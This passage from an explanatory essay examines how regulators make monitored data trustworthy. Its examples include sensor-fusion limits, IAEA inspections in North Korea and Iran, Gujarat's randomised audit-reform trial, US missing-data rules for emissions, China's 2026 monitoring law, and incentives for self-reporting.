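| It gives a wrong range, but never an implausibly wide one | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| It gives a wrong range of any width | 3f + 1 | 7 |

The last case needs more sensors because a false sensor can widen the result by reporting a range broad enough to overlap the honest ones. For example, if two honest sensors report 115–121 and 119–125 and a false one reports 100–140, every value from 115 to 125 lies in at least two ranges, so the result is wider than either honest range. Adding a third honest sensor at 117–123 narrows the result to 117–123, the values that lie in at least three of the four ranges.

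The top row shows how tamper evidence and redundancy work together. When a broken seal or failed signature identifies a false sensor, the regulator can discard it, and the remaining sensors can tolerate more false ones. All these limits depend on a good estimate of the largest number of sensors that could be false, which the regulator can't get from the formula.

With this method, the people who write a rule also have to decide what happens if the range straddles the threshold. Marzullo used the example of a pressure relief valve. If any value in the range is above the maximum safe pressure, the valve should open, because opening it unnecessarily is better than an explosion. By contrast, if a catalyst needs a minimum pressure, the control system should inject it only if every value in the range is high enough. A regulator could similarly respond to a suspected smallpox case if any value in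 the range crosses the threshold, but impose an automatic fine only if every value does.

Marzullo's method assumes that one trusted computer collects all the readings. Rival countries might not agree on such a computer and would then have to exchange readings directly, so a dishonest participant could send different numbers to different countries. Computer scientists call the challenge of reaching agreement despite such dishonesty the Byzantine generals problem. *Reaching Approximate Agreement* studies a version in which participants start with different numbers, such as sensor readings, and need to end up with roughly the same one.

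Suppose A, B and C share their readings, and C tells A that the level is 60 but tells B that it is 120. B then tells A that C said 120. A can't tell whether C sent two different numbers or B is lying about what C said. With unsigned messages, the honest participants can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all participants are dishonest, so tolerating one liar takes at least four participants. Signatures remove this limit, because A and B can compare C's two signed messages and show that they conflict. But participants can still agree on a false number if most of the original readings were false.

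### How nuclear safeguards combine protections

Nuclear inspectors have used several of these protections together for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A country declares its material and facilities, and the agency compares the declaration with what it finds. In 2024 the IAEA did this for 190 countries, with more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

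Nuclear inspectors can't stay at every site, so they need a way to tell whether anything has changed since their last visit. They may put cameras in stores of spent fuel and seals on parts of a reactor, according to a tutorial by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security. They also compare buildings with the designs the country submitted. The IAEA uses environmental sampling and satellite images too, which can reveal undeclared activity.

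| Protection | What it does | Stage it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit | Sensor, because the earlier measurement still applies | Material the country never declared |
| Cameras | Record what happens between visits | Sensor | Anything out of view, or after someone removes the camera |
| Authenticated data | Show whether anyone has altered an image or reading | Transmission and storage | What happens in front of the device |
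| Environmental sampling | Detects traces of nuclear material at a site | Sensor, as an independent check on the declaration | How much material there is, and places inspectors can't enter |
| Short-notice access | Gives a country little time to prepare a site | Sensor | Sites nobody knows about, and refusal |

The IAEA's staff analyse the evidence themselves, so the inspected country does not control the processing stage. The agency's board of governors, which represents 35 countries, makes the decision and can report a country to the UN Security Council.

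Short-notice access and sampling are most useful together. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA visited three sites in Iran that the government had not declared as nuclear, and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Seals and cameras could not have revealed this, because the agency installs them only at sites it already knows about.

### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, on 4 May 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from separating it. By July they had found inconsistencies, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

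The samples could test the declaration because the mix of plutonium isotopes, or variants, depends on how the fuel was used in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should therefore match each other and the reactor's declared history. North Korea's samples matched neither each other nor that history. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the two materials to "two gloves which don't match". According to IAEA (1993), the waste indicated that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium indicated that there was more waste somewhere. The analysis also suggested that there had been several operations instead of one.

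A declaration can contain honest errors, and Blix told the Security Council that the agency normally clears them up by investigating further. This time, months of questions didn't resolve them. The samples also couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, which was the most important question.

The agency then looked for the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 officials visited a building near the laboratory that appeared to have a single storey, containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed people covering a second site with earth and planting trees on it.

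North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It said both were military sites and objected to the agency's use of information from another country. The agency formally demanded access on 9 February 1993. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

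The samples worked well as an independent channel, exposing the gap within about two months even though North Korea had written the declaration and supplied the material. A ledger is easy to falsify, but it is much harder to make the isotopes in two separate materials match it. The pictures then showed inspectors where to look, which the samples could not have done.

None of this got the inspectors into the building. GAO's *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* reports that North Korea was still refusing environmental sampling at some facilities in 1998. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* records that North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras in 2002, and that the agency still couldn't confirm the declaration was complete ten years after it was made.

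### Iran after inspectors lost access

Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran accepted much closer monitoring than most countries do. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then withdrew its cooperation in steps, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring, including short-notice visits to undeclared places. In June 2022 it removed all the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the agreement, according to the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

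The agency says it lost "continuity of knowledge" as a result, meaning an unbroken record of what has happened to the equipment and material it monitors. Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and then use cameras to monitor the workshop that makes them. If the cameras record 50 more being made, the inspectors know to look for 1,050. If the cameras are removed for a year and Iran then shows the inspectors 1,050 machines, they can't tell whether the workshop made 50 or 500. Reinstalling the cameras doesn't recover the missing year, so the agency has concluded that it can't restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production.

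Iran still allowed regular inspections of its declared uranium until Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The agency withdrew them for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

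Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by that November, according to the IAEA (2025), but new attacks in February 2026 stopped their work again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that in June the agency could no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Inspectors went back to the Bushehr power plant in June and September, but it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so they can't find out there what happened to the stockpile.

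The agency now depends heavily on commercial satellite images. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show whether the vehicles were removing uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks began. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

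Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, and it worries that information about its programme could leak (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Those concerns are understandable after two rounds of bombing, but they don't explain why Iran removed the cameras in 2022. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium this highly enriched, but by November 2026 the agency had gone about 17 months without one.

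In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first time it had done so in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026). Without access, the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, though the lack of access doesn't prove that it has. Even an accurate new declaration from Iran would be hard to confirm.

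## Which rules make honest reporting pay?

Technical protections make a reading harder to falsify, but the monitored party still has the same incentive to try. Rules can change that, for example by stopping a company from choosing its own auditor or by penalising a missing reading more heavily than a bad one. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in India.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

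Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

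Working with the state regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
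- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. The limit for particles in boiler exhaust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the re-measurements put only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the limit, while the re-measurements found 59%. The bunching just under the limit therefore came from false reports, not from real cuts in emissions.

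Under the old rules, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while re-measurement found 14% in that range. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

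About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

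The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the rules probably depend on each other. If nobody re-measured, an auditor could take higher pay without reporting more honestly, and an auditor who hoped the plant would rehire it would still have a reason to be lenient.

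The researchers estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive". In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. However, the researchers had measured the effect for only two years, and they warned that it could fade if the people doing the re-measuring began to collude with the auditors.

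Illinois's AI law and China's emissions rules let the company choose its auditor or laboratory, as Gujarat did before the trial. Random assignment would be harder for AI, because few auditors have the skills and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complicated fields such as financial accounting, and longer assignments could work for AI too.

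### Making gaps expensive

Around 30% of the plants in the Gujarat trial filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close a plant for this. There were signs that, under the old rules, the plants that didn't file included especially heavy polluters. Improving audits achieves little if a plant can avoid trouble by not filing one.

US power plants have less to gain from missing data. They must continuously measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys and hold an emission allowance for every ton. When a monitor stops, the operator must fill in the missing hours under a federal rule, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is roughly the share of operating hours in which it produced valid data.

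Suppose a plant usually emits about 100 parts per million (ppm). Over its last 720 valid hours, 90% of readings were below 130 ppm, 95% were below 140 and the highest was 180. The plant could emit at most 500 ppm.

| Monitor availability | Value for a short gap | Value for a long gap | Long gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher | 130 ppm |
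| 90% to 95% | The same average (gaps up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 140 ppm |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading | 180 ppm |
| Below 80% | Highest possible concentration | Highest possible concentration | 500 ppm |

The rule is lenient about occasional short gaps, most of which are probably ordinary faults. Repeated gaps lower the monitor's availability and move the plant down the table. In the bottom rows, a plant with pollution controls can use a lower value if it can show that the controls were working properly during the gap, so it has a reason to keep other evidence.

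EPA's outdoor air network, by contrast, ignores missing days. In the earlier example, losing the 10 most polluted days of a quarter lowered its average from 9.3 micrograms to 8.0. Filling the gap from the monitor's own readings would leave the average at 8.0, because all 80 recorded days were at 8. If EPA instead filled the 10 days with a deliberately high value of 25, the average would be 9.9.

But if the monitor had simply broken down on 10 ordinary days, the true average would be 8.0, and filling in the high value would still raise the calculated average to 9.9, above the limit of 9.0. A power plant would pay for some extra allowances after such a mistake, while a county could be labelled nonattainment. Unfavourable values therefore suit a rule that charges by the ton, but an estimate from nearby monitors, as Mu and colleagues proposed, seems fairer when a single threshold decides the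 outcome.

The federal rule also creates new thresholds at 95%, 90% and 80% availability. If operators respond to the rule, their monitors' availability should bunch just above those thresholds. Checking for this would be one way to test whether the rule works, since its text shows only the incentive. But the bunching could reflect either better maintenance or misreported gaps.

### Replacing the step with a slope

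Suppose a rule costs a plant $10 million as soon as it emits more than 100 units. A plant at 101 gains $10 million by hiding one unit. If the charge instead rises evenly from zero at 100 units to $10 million at 120, the same plant gains only $0.5 million by hiding one.

The disadvantage is that plants now have some incentive to hide every further unit. A plant at 110 saves $0.5 million by hiding one unit under the slope, but would gain nothing under the step because it would still be over the limit.

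Whether this matters depends on how well the regulator can detect small lies. Suppose nobody can prove a lie of two units or less, and there is one plant at each whole number from 101 to 120. Under the step, the plants at 101 and 102 lie and together avoid $20 million. Under the slope, all 20 plants lie and together avoid $19.5 million. The lost money is almost the same, but ten times as many plants lie. The lies would also be harder to detect statistically under the slope, because most of the false reports would not cluster at 100.

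The slope deters lying much better if each hidden unit raises the risk of being caught. In the earlier example, each unit a company hid raised the chance of detection by two percentage points, and being caught cost $25 million. The expected penalty was therefore $0.5 million per hidden unit, exactly what a company would save by hiding a unit under the slope. No plant would gain by lying, whereas every plant between 100 and 120 did under the step.

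Gujarat offers some indirect evidence on graded penalties. Its regulator penalized worse violations more severely in practice, even though the legal standard was a single limit. Fewer than 10% of violations up to 1.5 times the standard led to a closure notice or an electricity cut-off, compared with more than 70% of those above ten times the standard. When the audits became more honest, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution and the rest hardly changed, which is what graded penalties should produce. But under the old rules auditors still put their false readings just below the standard, since any official limit makes a number just under it the obvious one to invent.

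### China's 2026 rules

China has concentrated on making falsification harder and punishing it more severely. Its regulation on environmental monitoring, the State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that have to monitor their own emissions must install video cameras at their main monitoring points. They must connect these cameras, and any automatic monitors that the law requires, to the regulator.

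When staff take samples by hand, they have to record how hard the plant was running and whether its pollution controls were on. That should make it easier to notice a sample taken during an unusually clean hour. Companies must normally keep the original records for at least five years.

The company and its head are both responsible for the accuracy of the data. A company that falsifies data faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $14,000 to $140,000), and the managers and staff directly responsible can each be fined up to 200,000 yuan. A laboratory can be fined up to 2 million yuan and banned from monitoring work.

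The company fine is small when judged by the deterrence condition. If a plant saves 5 million yuan a year by running its pollution controls less, a fine of 1 million wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The regulator can also halt production in serious cases, and that threat and the penalties for individuals probably matter more than the fine.

In December 2016, China's highest court announced that falsifying monitoring data, which had previously led to civil penalties, could count as a serious pollution crime, according to Davies and Westgate. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026) reports that the court and the national prosecutors' office amended their guidance in March 2026. The relevant provision makes it a crime for companies under the stricter form of discharge permit, and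 their staff, to tamper with automatic monitoring data while discharging certain pollutants. The amendment added particles, volatile organic compounds, phosphorus and nitrogen to the list of pollutants.

If the tampering also breaks the computer crime law used in Xi'an, the court applies whichever punishment is heavier, according to Ji (2026), in *两高”发布修改关于办理环境污染刑事案件适用法律若干问题的解释的决定*. The amendment also makes it easier to prosecute the staff of laboratories that sell many cheap false reports. Illegal income of 300,000 yuan was already enough for a serious offence, and 100,000 yuan is now enough if the laboratory issued a large number of false documents within a year.

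So far, the evidence of the regulation's effect is mostly official statements. In September 2026, more than eight months after the regulation took effect, the environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem (Xinhua, *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring*, 2026). Two days after that report, the ministry, the top court, prosecutors, police and the market regulator announced a joint notice on punishing such fraud (Gao, *五部门印发通知严惩生态环境技术服务机构弄虚作假*, 2026). This suggests that the new rules have not solved the problem, but fraud could still have fallen, since the minister's statement doesn't measure it. Comparing plants' reports with satellite data from before and after January 2026 would be more informative.

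The September campaign asks monitoring agencies to inspect themselves and list any problems, and uses spot checks to catch agencies that leave something out. A dishonest laboratory will report its problems only if it fears the spot checks. The regulation also bars laboratories from taking on work with a conflict of interest, but a company can still hire the laboratory that tests its emissions. A camera can show that someone took a sample, but not that the laboratory reported the right result.

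### Surprise visits and insiders

The ordinary audits in Gujarat took place on dates arranged in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day. The re-measurement visits were unannounced. The trial can't separate the effect of surprise from the rest of the package, but it provides weak evidence that surprise checks help. Auditors working under the old rules, who didn't expect anyone to check them, reported more accurately after a surprise re-measurement at one of their plants, although Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

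More inspections alone may not achieve much. The same researchers ran a separate trial in Gujarat that increased ordinary inspections at randomly chosen plants. The regulator inspected and cited those plants more than twice as often, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. On the extra visits, inspectors found many small violations but no additional extreme ones of the kind that led to costly penalties.

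An insider may know where to look. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. A likely reason is that whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Industries differ in other ways too, and most of these frauds did not involve sensors.

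Shipping is a closer parallel, because ships keep their own records of how they dispose of oily waste. Under US law, a court can give up to half of the fine to people whose information leads to a conviction. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million for dumping oily waste and covering it up. A newly hired engineer had reported the dumping, and the court later awarded him $1 million. Paying only after a conviction discourages false accusations, though a whistleblower may wait years for the money.

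China's 2026 regulation gives anyone the right to report a violation but doesn't mention a reward. It forbids officials to retaliate against people who refuse to help break monitoring rules, but it doesn't place the same ban on companies, so a factory worker who reports a false reading would need protection from some other law.

### Protecting people who report bad news first

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that lower penalties for those who come forward can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose reporting a breach costs a company $10 million, while hiding it carries a 30% chance of losing $25 million. Hiding costs $7.5 million on average, so the company hides the breach. If the regulator charges just under $7.5 million to companies that report before anyone asks, reporting becomes cheaper. A breach still costs the company about as much as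 before, so it has no new reason to commit one, and the regulator finds out without an inspection.

Aviation has the longest experience with this kind of protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots and other aviation staff. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People have filed well over a million reports, so many are willing to describe their own mistakes when it is safe. The waiver excludes deliberate violations, so the system's success is weak evidence about people who falsify data.

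China has a narrower version for faulty monitors. Under the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *关于发布《污染物排放自动监测设备标记规则》的公告* (2022), a plant that flags a fault in its data, normally by noon the next day, counts as having reported it. For waste incinerators, the ministry's *生活垃圾焚烧发电厂自动监测数据应用管理规定* (2019) treats data as valid if the plant hasn't flagged a fault, so an operator that stays silent can't blame the instrument later. The 2026 regulation counts flagging a fault that never happened as falsification.

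The March 2026 guidance lets courts be lenient to polluters who repair the damage, which rewards repair more than reporting. Countries that report an outbreak early have even less protection. South Africa, for example, faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant.

### Separating the alert from the penalty

A computer can send an alert within minutes of a suspicious reading and leave the decision to punish to a person. The false flags from the UN's methane model would have been a nuisance if sent as requests to check a valve, but issuing them as fines would have caused a scandal like Robodebt.

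However, recipients can easily ignore an alert that has no consequences, and most recipients of the UN's methane alerts have done so. One solution is to penalise operators for failing to answer an alert, without treating the alert itself as proof of a violation. Similarly, China's regulation requires a company that notices abnormal data from its automatic monitor to report it promptly, then check and repair the instrument. A company that fails to do so can be fined 20,000 to 200,000 yuan, even if nobody shows that the plant exceeded its limit.

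People also need a way to challenge a penalty, but a right of appeal may protect very few of them. Michigan eventually reversed most of the fraud findings that people had not appealed. An agency should therefore check the evidence before imposing a penalty, and send the accused party the readings and calculation behind it.

The agency should also wait to collect the fine until the appeal is over. It can still order a plant to stop a dangerous release immediately, so a polluter that appeals simply to gain time would delay only the fine.
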